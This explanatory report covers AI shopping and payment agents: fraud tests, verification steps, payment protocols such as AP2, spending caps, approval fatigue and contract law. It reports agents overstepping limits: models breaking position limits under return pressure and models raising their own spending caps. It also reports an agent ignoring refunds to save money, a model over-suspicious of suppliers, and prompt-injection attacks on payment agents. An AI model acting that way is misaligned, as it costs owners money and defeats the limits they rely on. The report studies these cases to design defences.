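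Only 13 of the 492 deceived agents that went ahead opened a page with terms, reviews or contact details after the sign of fraud appeared. When Wu and colleagues told two models that they could consult other websites, neither did so in 100 runs.

In tests on three of the models, agents were deceived 24 percentage points less often when they were given a one-sentence warning that some sites might be scams. Telling agents that their payments were real and irreversible reduced the rate by only one point, which suggests that thinking the money was fake was not why they had paid.

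### The cost of suspicion

An agent can also suspect fraud where there is none. In the first Vending-Bench, according to The Decoder, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had cheated it and sent increasingly wild legal threats. Some models in that test misread delivery schedules, which can make an honest supplier seem dishonest. Before accusing anyone, an agent should check the agreed delivery date and ask where the goods are.

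An agent that dismissed every complaint as a trick would leave customers with valid complaints as badly off as those whose refund requests Claude Opus 5 ignored to save money. A request for a $3.50 refund deserves less investigation than a request for a free PlayStation.

Avoiding fraud is not enough to make a buyer successful. In *E-Commerce Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol far outearned Claude Opus 4.7 despite losing much more to fraudulent suppliers. This doesn't prove that Opus 4.7 was too cautious, because the two models differed in too many other ways. Claude Fable 5.2 is a clearer case of excessive caution, since it missed out on bulk discounts because it was suspicious of its suppliers.

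*ScamWorld* tests the same agents on how often they fall for scams and how often they fail to complete legitimate tasks. The six models completed 94% to 100% of their tasks on legitimate sites. GPT-5.6 Luna fell for scams least often but also completed the fewest legitimate tasks, while Claude Haiku 5.5 completed all of them and fell for 18% of the scams. The warning reduced completion on legitimate sites by three percentage points.

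The prepayment figures show when such a warning would be worthwhile. If a share *f* of sellers are fraudulent, the warning saves 0.24 × $300 = $72 for each fraudulent seller the agent meets and costs 0.03 × $120 = $3.60 for each honest one. It pays when

72f > 3.6 × (1 − f)

which means when more than about 5% of sellers are fraudulent. An agent buying from unknown websites should probably have the warning, while one that reorders from the same few wholesalers may not need it.

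Cautious agents could reject honest sellers more often in practice than in the test. Wu and colleagues deliberately made the signs of fraud visible, and certain fake signs of trustworthiness appeared only on the scam sites. An honest small supplier with a clumsy website and a personal bank account would be harder to classify than the 53 legitimate sites they used.

*Agent Bazaar* also measures purchases from both honest and dishonest sellers. Karten and colleagues trained a small model to buy cars in their market. It detected 92% of the fake sellers, up from 88% before training, and bought from them 11% of the time. During training, it bought from honest sellers only 17% to 33% of the time. That rate is low partly because the rules let a buyer take at most one car per round, so the missed purchases can't all be counted as honest sellers wrongly rejected.

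Neither study follows an agent's dealings with the same suppliers for months, when a refusal can mean losing a series of good orders. *E-Commerce Bench* could fill this gap because it fixes in advance which suppliers are fraudulent. It could measure both the money that agents send to dishonest suppliers and the profitable offers that they refuse from honest ones.

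## How can an agent verify a transaction?

A shop agent checks a payment mostly by reading messages, many of them written by the person who wants the money. The agent can check more reliably by splitting the task into five questions and getting each answer from someone who doesn't gain if the agent pays.

| Question | Check | Independent source | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the payee? | Compare the name and account with the supplier record | A record saved before the request arrived | A supplier that was dishonest from the start |
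| Does the agent have authority to pay? | Look for an approval that covers this payee and amount | The owner, or a record the owner signed | An approval that the owner gave by mistake |
| Do the terms match the agreement? | Compare the invoice with the order, line by line | The shop's stored copy of the order | A bad price that the agent agreed to |
| Did the goods arrive? | Compare the invoice with a count | Whoever opened the boxes | Faults that a count doesn't reveal, such as stale coffee |
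| Can the payment still be reversed? | Look up the rules and deadline for this payment method | The bank or card issuer | A deadline that the agent later forgets |

An agent has to check the payee's identity, the owner's approval and the delivery of the goods separately, because confirming one doesn't confirm the others. For example, it can pay the right wholesaler, with the owner's approval, for cans that never arrived.

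### An invoice with new bank details

Suppose the wholesaler accepted the agent's counter-offer of $200 in advance and $700 on delivery for 300 cans of iced coffee. The day after the delivery, the agent receives an email from the wholesaler's usual address with an invoice for the remaining $700 and a note that the company has changed banks.

The agent should first compare the order, the delivery record and the invoice, which accountants call three-way matching. The order was for 300 cans at $3 each. The person who restocks the machine counted 280, but the invoice charges for 300. The shop therefore owes 280 × $3 − $200 = $640, and the agent should query the extra $60 on the invoice.

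Matching doesn't show who will receive the money. A thief who has been reading the wholesaler's mailbox knows the quantity, price and deposit, and can copy a genuine invoice and change only the account number. The forged invoice would match as well as the real one.

The agent or the owner should therefore check the new account by calling the wholesaler on a phone number that the shop saved when it first became a customer, and should ask for the account number instead of reading it out. The phone number on the invoice is useless for this, because whoever wrote the invoice chose it. Even the saved email address isn't good enough, since the thief may control that mailbox.

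Asking the sender to confirm the change doesn't help verify it, because an honest supplier and a thief will both say yes. Suppose 10% of change notices are fraudulent. If both kinds of sender always confirm, the chance of fraud after a confirmation is still 10%. If thieves always confirm but suppliers do so only 90% of the time, a confirmation raises the chance of fraud to 11%.

A call to the saved number is different because the thief probably doesn't answer it. If the wholesaler confirms 98% of genuine changes, and a careless clerk confirms 2% of false ones, the chance of fraud after a confirmation is

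(0.1 × 0.02) / (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.98) ≈ 0.2%

In the *ScamWorld* tests, agents rarely looked for outside evidence before paying, which suggests that few will make this call unprompted. The shop's payment software could hold any payment to a changed account until someone has recorded the call.

### Mandates, step by step

New payment standards deal mainly with authority. They rely on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or pay. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has altered the record.

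Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The first version had three kinds of mandate. In an intent mandate, the user signed the limits for a purchase that the agent would make later. A cart mandate listed the exact goods and price, and the merchant signed it before the user did. A payment mandate showed the bank and card network that an agent was involved and whether a person was present.

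Version 0.2 replaced these with checkout mandates and payment mandates, each of which can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits, and a closed one authorises a particular purchase. The open checkout mandate therefore serves the same purpose as the old intent mandate, and the closed one serves the same purpose as the cart mandate. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents payments made with nobody present as a main addition in the new version.

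Suppose the wholesaler accepts AP2 and the owner wants the agent to buy coffee overnight. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the following steps.

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate (300 cans, from either of two wholesalers) and an open payment mandate (this card, at most $900).
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code and not on a language model, shows the owner both drafts. The owner approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them with the owner's key. Both mandates name the agent's public key, so nobody else can use them.
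3. The agent fills a cart. The wholesaler signs a checkout that lists the goods and the total price.
4. The agent writes closed versions of both mandates for this checkout and signs them with its own key. Each contains the checkout's hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks the payee and amount against the owner's limits, then issues a token that can pay for this purchase.
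6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the wholesaler, which checks that the goods are within the owner's limits and that the hash matches its own offer.
7. The wholesaler's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout and takes the money. The processor signs a payment receipt and the wholesaler signs a checkout receipt.

If the owner is present, they see the finished checkout and sign the closed mandates directly. A wholesaler that can't tell whether an order fits the limits can refuse it and have the agent bring the owner back to decide.

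Afterwards, the wholesaler can prove that the owner approved limits covering this order. The bank can prove that the owner allowed a payment of this size to this payee, although it doesn't see the shopping list. The shared hash links the two records, so the parties can combine them as evidence in a dispute. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP, 2026), a shopping standard that works with AP2, also requires the buyer's side to include the merchant's signature in what it signs, which prevents either side from later substituting a different offer.

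The strength of this proof depends on who holds the signing key. AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign for the owner with its own key. The signature then shows only that the company vouches for the owner's consent. The agent must not have access to that key, or it could approve its own purchases.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which outside text takes control of a model, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. For example, a hijacked agent might use one open mandate for several purchases. The agent's software must therefore use ordinary code to stop the agent from signing a second purchase until it has a receipt rejecting the first. Banks and card networks may also reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

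The documentation's sample mandate has a $200 ceiling, for a pair of trainers that cost $199, and expires after an hour. It doesn't do the same job as the shop's $200 rule, because AP2's standard limits can cover the payee, the size of each payment, the total budget and the dates, but not whether earlier goods have arrived. An owner could define a new kind of limit that depends on delivery, but anyone checking a mandate has to reject it if it contains a limit they don't recognise, so the shop's bank would have to support the new limit first.

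AP2 would also help little with the emailed invoice. Its mandates specify a payee by an identifier, a name and optionally a website, not by a bank account, and the documentation still lists real-time bank transfers as a future addition.

### The card networks and x402

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant check, before verifying a transaction, whether a visitor to its website is an approved agent or some other bot. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the agent signs its request to the website. The merchant reconstructs the signed text from the request and tests the signature with the agent's public key. VentureBeat reports that merchants, or the companies that run their websites, check the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains that each signature also includes a single-use code, so a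 thief who copies a request can't send it again.

Visa says that before approving a purchase, a merchant must recognise the agent and know whether it acts for an authenticated user and carries valid instructions from that user. A registered agent may still have misread those instructions.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, a draft specification, is closer to AP2. It uses a chain of credentials as evidence that an agent stayed within the scope a person had delegated to it. A summary by Legal Context Protocol describes three layers. In the first, which lasts about a year, the card issuer links the customer to a card. In the second, the customer signs the agent's limits.

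These schemes may eventually merge. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, took on both AP2 and Verifiable Intent, which Google helped develop. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop them further, according to FIDO Alliance (2026). EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, asked for comments on its own framework by the end of September, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*. The Paypers' *Ant International expands AMP, partners with Visa* describes another project to help payment networks identify agents in compatible ways. For now, a small wholesaler might have to choose between supporting several schemes and supporting none.

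The x402 standard suits a different kind of purchase, in which software pays a website directly for something such as a single piece of data. It is named after the web status code 402, which means "payment required". An agent requests the data, and the website's server replies with a price. The agent then sends the request again with a signed payment. The server checks that the payment is valid, prepares the data, and submits the payment to a blockchain.

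A service called a facilitator can both check and submit the transaction, and Coinbase offers a separate command for each step. The agent's signature covers one transfer of a fixed amount, as Fireblocks explains, so the seller can't use it to take more later. The facilitator never holds the money, according to Cloudflare, so it is not an escrow service.

This arrangement protects the server better than the agent. The server verifies the signed payment before it starts work, but the agent has no such assurance that the data will be correct, and it can't reverse a confirmed blockchain transfer. Refunds are also hard to audit. x402 specifies the messages in one exchange but not the stages before and after it, according to a draft that an individual contributor submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body. An auditor with only the receipts can't tell whether a refund followed a real payment.

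### What a signature cannot show

*Whispers of Wealth*, a January 2026 study that attacked AP2 with prompt injection, describes AP2's mandates as part of a secure chain of evidence from the user's intent to the final transaction. The agent drafts the first document in that chain. If the owner asks for "coffee for the summer", meaning beans, and the agent drafts a mandate for 300 cans, a hurried owner may approve it. Every later signature will then be valid even though the order is wrong. AP2 requires the agent to state what it thinks the owner wants before it buys anything unattended, which helps if the owner reads the statement.

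The first version of AP2 discusses a similar mistake, in which an agent chooses blue shoes instead of red ones and the user approves the cart. The signed mandate shows that the user accepted the blue shoes, but not that anyone had noticed the colour.

A signature also can't show that a seller is honest. A fraudulent wholesaler can sign a checkout for coffee it doesn't have. The signature proves what the wholesaler offered, but not that it meant to deliver, though this proof may help the shop complain later. A list of permitted payees offers more protection if the owner checked the sellers on it. If the agent found the wholesaler through a search and added it to the draft, the list only records the agent's judgement.

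A mandate also can't show that a purchase was wise. If other suppliers sell the same 300 cans for $700, an order at $900 is still within the owner's limit and passes every check in AP2. The protocol relies on the owner's limits to cap the loss from bad choices, so an owner who sets a limit of $900 should be prepared for the agent to spend all of it on a bad purchase.

None of these signatures shows that the goods arrived, since the parties sign before anything ships. AP2's checkout receipt confirms only the order.

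### Escrow and payment on delivery

Escrow postpones the payment until the buyer has better evidence. The shop sends $900 to a third party, which tells the wholesaler that it has the money. The wholesaler then ships the coffee, and the agent has, say, three days to accept the goods or object. The third party pays the wholesaler if the agent accepts, or holds the money until the two sides settle the dispute if the agent objects. The wholesaler therefore gets nothing if it never ships, and the shop can't simply take its money back once it has the coffee.

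The buyer's protection depends on what triggers the release of payment. If a courier's "delivered" status is enough, a dishonest seller can send a box of bricks and still be paid. If silence counts as acceptance after three days, an agent that runs only when someone writes to it may miss the deadline to object. An agent that accepts because the seller's email says the parcel has arrived gives up its protection and gets nothing in return. Payment should be held until the person who opened the boxes has counted the contents, and the agent's scaffold should schedule that check when the order is placed.

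The shop should also choose the escrow service, or at least look it up independently. A fraudulent seller can suggest a service it runs itself, and the agent would then send the full $900 to the thief.

With payment on delivery, nobody has to hold the money. The shop pays when the coffee arrives, so it loses nothing if the wholesaler never ships. The wholesaler takes the risk instead, because it has paid for transport and the shop may refuse the goods. If the driver demands payment before anyone opens the boxes, the shop knows only that some boxes arrived. A $200 deposit with $700 due after a count divides the risk between the shop and the wholesaler.

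### Why a smart contract needs a witness

A smart contract can act as the escrow service. It could hold $900 and pay the wholesaler once 300 cans have arrived. But every computer that checks the blockchain must be able to rerun the code and get the same result, so the contract can use only data recorded on the blockchain. Somebody must therefore report the number of cans in the stockroom before the contract can pay.

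Programmers call the source of such a report an oracle. The contract can confirm that the courier's key signed a message reading "300 cans delivered", but not that the message is true. If the boxes were empty, the contract will still pay the wholesaler, as its code requires, and the shop has no card issuer to ask for the money back.

More reporters can make errors rarer. Suppose three people report on each delivery, each is wrong 5% of the time, and the contract follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

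3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

If all three reporters copy the same tracking page, the error rate stays at 5%, because they amount to one source. The wholesaler might also bribe the reporters, since a reporter who earns $1 per delivery decides where $900 goes. Reporters could post bonds to discourage this, but then someone has to establish who lied.

A smart contract needs no oracle for facts already on its blockchain, such as whether one digital asset has arrived in exchange for another. It can make both transfers happen together or not at all. For physical goods such as canned coffee, an outside source must confirm delivery, whatever technology holds the money.

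### When a check is worth its cost

A check saves money only if there is a fraud, the check catches it, and the agent then doesn't pay. Its value before its cost is therefore

fraud rate × share of frauds caught × amount at risk

If 10% of requests are fraudulent and a phone call catches 80% of them, calling before a $300 payment prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.8 × $300 = $24. If the call costs $5 of the owner's time, it is worth making for this payment and, at the same rates, for any payment above $62.50.

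False alarms reduce the check's value, as with the *ScamWorld* warning. If the check also stops 5% of honest deals that would each have earned the shop $120, its value falls by $5.40 to $18.60.

If the shop can get some of its money back, it risks less than the full payment. If disputes with the card issuer would recover 70% of fraud losses, a $300 card payment puts only $90 at risk, and the same check is worth $7.20 before accounting for false alarms. The agent should therefore find out whether it can reverse a payment before deciding how carefully to check it.

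A second check is worth less than the first, and almost nothing if it relies on the same source. After the first check, only 2% of the original requests are both fraudulent and undetected, so a second, independent check that catches 80% of these is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $300 = $4.80, slightly less than the phone call costs.

The agent should also check more when something has changed. If 0.5% of ordinary invoices from a known wholesaler are fraudulent, calling about a $700 invoice is worth $2.80, too little to justify the call. If the invoice gives new bank details and 10% of such invoices are fraudulent, the same call is worth $56.

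Even at a 10% fraud rate, checking a one-cent x402 payment is worth less than a tenth of a cent, so only automatic checks make sense. But an agent that makes 10,000 such payments to one seller has $100 at risk, and occasionally testing that seller's data could be worth about $8 over the series.

These estimates must also account for thieves who adapt. If they learn that the shop calls only about payments above $62.50, they will send invoices for $60. At the original fraud rate, a call about a $60 invoice is worth $4.80, just below its cost. Once 15% of small invoices are fraudulent, the call is worth $7.20. The agent could call about a random sample of small invoices to discourage thieves and detect a rise in the fraud rate.

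## Which safeguards limit the damage when a rule fails?

Some frauds get past every check, and an agent may skip a check or forget its own rule. The shop's possible losses then depend on limits that apply whatever the agent decides. *Agent Contracts* (2026) distinguishes soft enforcement of a budget, where the agent reads its budget in the prompt but may exceed it, from hard enforcement, where the surrounding software halts the agent when the budget runs out.

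Soft enforcement can fail even with agents that refuse to break a limit when asked. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models as portfolio managers, with a limit on how much they could put into one risky asset. No model made a trade above the limit when the user asked for one. But when the models instead had a return target to meet, two broke the limit in 92% and 94% of their trades, and two more did so in over 30%.

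In a longer test, Ling and colleagues raised the target every ten periods. All eight models stayed within the limit for the first ten periods. Once no permitted trade could reach the target, 87.5% of trades broke the limit on average, and seven models jumped from no violations to a rate of 90% or more. When the target stayed constant, no model broke the limit. An owner who waits for a gradual rise in violations would therefore notice too late. The models tested are older than the best models of late 2026, but a shop owner could create the same pressure by setting a sales target that nobody can reach with $200 deposits.

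### Do enforced limits hold?

A check outside the model can stop a payment that someone has talked the model into making. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) collected 4,371 attacks written by people competing for $6,500 in prizes, who targeted a payment agent in a simulated bank. The study replayed the attacks against 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with and without software that checked every transfer against a written policy. Where the policy allowed only certain recipients, models without the check paid someone else in 140 of 76,842 runs. Models with the check never did so in 69,297 runs, and they still made a successful payment in 25,370 of them.

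The rate of forbidden payments was already below 0.2% without the check, and five of the 14 models never made one. But two of the 790 attack sessions produced half of the 140 forbidden payments, so a single new trick could raise the rate substantially. Most of these payments followed messages that falsely showed the recipient as verified. The messages fooled seven models but had no effect on the software, which compared the actual recipient with the list.

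Under the strictest policy that allowed payments, 79.4% of runs without the check included a payment request, nearly always to the one approved recipient. The check lets such payments through whether or not the recipient is owed the money. Uchibeke also founded the company that develops the check, but others can recount the results from the published data. Every message in the test was an attack, so the study can't measure how many honest payments the check would block.

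Enforcement can also help an agent finish its work. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied agents that handled airline bookings with tools that carried out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbade. Adding four software checks raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0% for GPT-4o-mini. In a smaller test with GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. A forbidden change usually made the task fail, but when a check rejected a request, the agent could look for a permitted way to finish. It didn't always find one, and in one task the agent kept getting the same rejection.

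One of the checks blocked 161 cancellations, all correctly, but another, on baggage, was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks. An owner should test each limit on both ordinary and forbidden payments before relying on it.

### The $200 rule as a software limit

Reddy and colleagues' method works only for rules that software can decide from recorded facts. The amount of a payment is such a fact, but whether a delivery has been made may not be. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes agents that break a policy because they can't see the facts it depends on when they act. Software that enforces a rule about delivery has the same problem if nobody has recorded the delivery.

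Somebody also has to choose what the phrase means.

| Meaning of "has not yet delivered" | Result |
|---|---|
| The supplier has never delivered anything | One small delivery removes the limit for good |
| This order is incomplete | The shop can't pay for 280 cans while 20 are missing |
| The shop has paid for more than it has received | The limit follows the money at risk |

The last meaning is closest to the purpose of the rule. Before each payment, the software would check that

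money already paid + this payment − value of goods received ≤ $200

For the coffee order, the limit allows the $200 deposit but blocks another $250 before delivery, because that would bring the total paid to $450. After 280 cans worth $840 arrive, the shop owes $640, and the limit allows that payment. It would also allow the wholesaler's incorrect $700 invoice, because the shop would then have paid only $60 more than the cans are worth ($200 + $700 − $840). The limit caps what the shop can lose to a supplier, but the shop still has to compare invoices with deliveries.

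The software version of the rule loses some of the judgment that a person, or a good agent, would apply to the original. Rent and insurance involve no deliveries, so the software would block a $600 annual premium. It would count dented cans at full value unless someone marked them down. A supplier trading under two names would get two limits. The owner can add exceptions and link accounts, but each fix needs another record that someone other than the agent keeps accurate. If the agent can enter "300 cans received", it can lift its own limit.

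### Payment controls

The owner can combine the $200 limit with more general controls.

| Control | What it prevents | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per payment | A single ruinous payment | The agent splits the sum |
| Cap per day | Small payments that add up | The agent takes on debts instead |
| Approved payees | Payments to strangers | An approved supplier turns dishonest |
| Expiring permission | Spending after the need has passed | The owner renews it out of habit |
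| Waiting period | Payments made in a hurry | Nobody looks at the payment while it waits |
| Separate roles for ordering and paying | One deceived agent completing a purchase | Both agents believe the same message |
| Human approval above a threshold | Large mistakes | The person approves without reading |
| Revocation | Further losses after discovery | The money has already gone |
| Logs the agent cannot alter | Hidden or misreported payments | Nobody reads them |

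Where a limit is enforced matters as much as its size. A cap in the agent's payment tool won't limit purchases the agent makes by typing a card number into a website, but a cap set by the card issuer covers both kinds of payment. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) therefore recommends putting hard limits as close to the wallet as possible.

Permissions should expire because users' wishes change. In Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk*, Donald Kossmann of the payment-dispute company Chargebacks911 warns that a permission may stay valid long after the user stops wanting what it allows. For example, a permission to buy iced coffee for the summer should end in September.

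Dividing roles between two agents helps only if they rely on different information. Otherwise the same message can deceive both. In Project Vend, the second agent, Seymour Cash, was no harder to fool than the first. An agent that pays suppliers, for example, should receive the order and the delivery count, but not the suppliers' emails.

Revocation stops only future payments. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a design for agent wallets, lets the owner freeze an agent at any moment. Wang notes that a freeze can't recall a transaction the wallet has already signed, money already in escrow or a spending allowance already granted to someone else. The owner needs a list of these to cancel them one by one.

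*Mandato* (2026) describes a tamper-resistant log. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. An outside service also timestamps the log, which makes it hard to replace the whole chain. Such a log proves what the agent did, but it helps only if someone reads it. In *Springdrift*, Brady (2026) logged a single agent in detail for 23 days and collected 24,035 entries, about a thousand a day. A shop owner would do better to read a short daily list of payments from the bank and keep the full log for investigating problems.

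### The worst loss

With a daily cap, the owner can calculate the most that the shop could lose.

worst loss = daily cap × days until someone notices

If the daily cap is $200 and the owner notices after three days, the most the owner can lose is $600. This limit holds whether the agent is forgetful, mistaken or under a thief's control, so the owner doesn't need to estimate how likely it is to fail. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) states the same guarantee for a single budget period, provided that the software checks every payment before it goes through.

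The maximum loss under a spending cap depends on how the software counts spending. If a $200 daily cap resets at midnight, and the agent goes wrong at 11 p.m. on Monday and the owner notices exactly three days later, the agent can use four daily allowances and lose $800. Wang's design limits spending over any 24-hour period, which keeps the loss to $600. It also sets the money aside before signing a payment, so that two simultaneous requests can't both be approved against the same $200.

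A cap on single payments does not limit an agent's total losses. Under a $200 cap, the agent can still pay $900 as four payments of $200 and one of $100. At ten payments of $200 a day, it could lose $6,000 in three days without breaking the cap. An agent that can start helper agents could likewise evade a daily cap by splitting payments among them, if each helper had its own cap. *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, prevents this by subtracting each helper's budget from the budget of the agent that started it.

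Software limits also have bugs. An earlier version of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by giving its helper a negative one. The same version ignored a dollar budget that had run out. The developers have fixed both problems. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, describes a cap that records each cost only afterwards and then blocks the next attempt. Spending can exceed such a cap by as much as the last payment. The company system in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) has its spending rules on by default, because a cap that someone forgot to enable "silently does nothing". The owner can check whether a cap is on by attempting a payment that it should block.

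A cap on payments does not limit debts. Suppose the agent signs a contract for $900 of coffee a month for a year. It pays nothing that day, but the shop now owes $10,800, which is 18 times the worst loss the cap was supposed to allow. *APEX* counts only settled payments towards its daily budget, so an unpaid bill uses up none of it. Promises to customers are just as dangerous. The Andon Labs agent that sold a Cybertruck for $1 took on a large liability while receiving money.

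The cap limits debts only if it applies when the agent commits the shop to a contract and counts the contract's whole value. This works for orders placed through the shop's software, but the agent can also commit the shop by emailing "agreed". The owner could have the scaffold hold back emails that accept an offer. Alternatively, the owner could tell suppliers that an order is valid only with a number issued by the ordering software, though a supplier that never received this notice would still expect to be paid.

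### Who may change a limit?

A limit does not constrain an agent that can loosen it immediately. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, tested a commercial agent wallet and found that nine of ten models raised their own spending cap in at least one run. Changes to a limit therefore have to require approval that the agent cannot control.

Tightening a limit is usually harmless, so the agent can be allowed to do it immediately. The changes that Wang lists as needing the owner's approval all loosen limits. The owner must give a fingerprint or face scan to raise a spending limit, widen the agent's powers or clear the list of approved payees. Adding one payee or extending an expiry date takes an ordinary confirmation. Letting the agent tighten limits freely does carry a small risk, since someone who tricks it into cutting its spending cap to zero can block its spending until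 the owner restores the cap.

The owner can delay any loosening of the cap. Suppose a higher cap takes effect two days after the agent asks for it. If the agent goes wrong and immediately asks for a cap of $5,000, it can lose $200 on each of the first two days and $5,000 on the third, for a total of $5,400. The delay preserves the $600 bound only if it lasts at least as long as the owner takes to notice a problem. Notifying the owner of each request would shorten that time.

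Delaying a new limit protects against passing pressure but does little against an agent that has adopted a false belief and will ask again tomorrow. A second party can stop that agent by refusing approval, but may not if they are careless or have heard the same sales pitch. It is safer to use both, with the owner approving the new limit and the change taking effect the next day. The same procedure should cover anything else that lets more money out, including a new payee, a second account or a correction to the delivery record.

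### What the limits cost

Strict spending caps also block legitimate purchases. *APEX* tested limits of $10 per request and $100 a day on software that bought data. Spending fell from $550 to $400 and the success rate from 66.7% to 52.8%, compared with the same payment system without limits. The limits blocked 30 more requests, 20 of them in the normal-use scenario, where half of all requests failed once the budget had run out. The payments were simulated, and the size of the drop in success rate reflects Uddin and colleagues' choice to set the budget below the demand they had scripted.

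The shop would have the same trouble. A $200 daily cap would block the $640 it owes for coffee already in the stockroom. Raising the cap to $700 would let that payment through but increase the worst loss over three days to $2,100. A better option would be to keep the $200 cap for everything else and add a separate allowance for approved suppliers, up to the value of the goods the restocker has counted. Money spent under that allowance pays for coffee the shop already has, as long as it reaches the right account.

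Human approval is a flexible safeguard, but people stop reading the requests they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding tool approve 97% of its requests for permission. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one request in each session, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

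A shop owner might do better than the testers, since the testers were not protecting their own projects or money and Anthropic was making the case for its automated check. But if an owner caught only 5% of frauds, asking the owner to approve a $300 payment with a 10% chance of fraud would prevent an expected loss of only $1.50, while phoning the supplier would prevent an expected loss of $24.

Some people avoid deciding on permission requests. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away, and three said they read them carefully. With a payment agent, clicking that button would raise its spending limit without the owner considering the increase. Wang also warns that an attacker could wear an owner down with, say, 50 requests in half an hour.

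Asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions may help. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw, compared with 3% of individual requests. A shop owner could approve the week's orders together instead of each payment. The approval screen should also show running totals, because five payments of $200 look harmless one at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes such a screen, which links each proposed action to the earlier steps and shows their combined consequence.

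Emergencies are the hardest case for a rigid limit. Suppose the shop's fridge fails on a Sunday, a repair costs $500, and $1,200 of stock will spoil by Monday. If the cap blocks the repair and nobody can reach the owner, the shop loses the stock and still has to fix the fridge. Wang's design allows a separate emergency policy with its own thresholds. The owner could approve one repair firm in advance, for up to $500 a month. Because that permission depends on who receives the payment, no other supplier could use it by inventing an emergency. The design lets a payment through if any policy permits it, so the agent could also spend the $500 on a day when nothing is broken. The worst loss over three days rises from $600 to $1,100, but the extra $500 can only go to the approved firm.

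## Who bears the loss when an agent is cheated or breaks a contract?

The owner usually bears the loss first, because the law generally treats an agent's contracts and payments as the owner's. The owner may then recover some of it from the other party, a bank or the company that supplied the agent. The amount recovered depends on the country, the payment method and the surviving records.

### How software binds its owner

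When the shop agent emails "agreed" to an order for 300 cans, the contract is between the owner and the wholesaler. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act supports this result. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, as it appears in the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person.

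The act removes only one objection to such contracts, that no human took part. According to an explanation in the records of the Alaska Legislature, the act is not a general contracting statute. Ordinary contract law still determines whether the emails amounted to an offer and an acceptance, and whether a mistake undoes the deal.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) is a template from the United Nations' trade law commission that binds nobody until a country enacts it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on who an automated action is attributed to. If they haven't agreed, it is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. To identify that person, the accompanying guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A shop that rents its agent from a software company would therefore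 normally be the party to the coffee contract. The guide adds that attributing the action doesn't settle who is liable, and that the shop keeps any claim it has against the software company.

Under an optional article, the other side can't rely on an agent's action if the owner could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the owner didn't expect it. When the Andon Labs agent sold a Tesla Cybertruck for $1, the buyer surely knew that no owner would expect such a sale. But an owner who had watched the agent give away stock for weeks might reasonably have expected something similar, and could then lose the protection.

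Under Article 10, using an automated system does not by itself relieve a party of the consequences of breaking the law, so an owner whose agent fixed prices with competitors couldn't simply blame the software.

### Quoine and Air Canada

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal applied the law of mistake to a contract between programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the orders that kept its market active. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed those orders. The program lost access to outside prices, and the exchange gradually ran short of orders.

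The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might be unable to repay it, so the software automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program defaulted to 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

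The majority held that Quoine had no right to cancel. The customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contract. The judges added that even if the mistake had counted, B2C2 would have lost only if it had known of the mistake or, in some circumstances, if it should have known. Since a program has no knowledge in the legal sense, the judges examined the person who wrote B2C2's program. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept a price of 10 bitcoin, and whether he set the price to exploit that. They accepted that he had mainly wanted to protect the firm against unexpected events. Knowledge gained at any time before the contract is formed can count, so an owner who discovers a mistake and leaves the program running to profit from it could still lose the deal.

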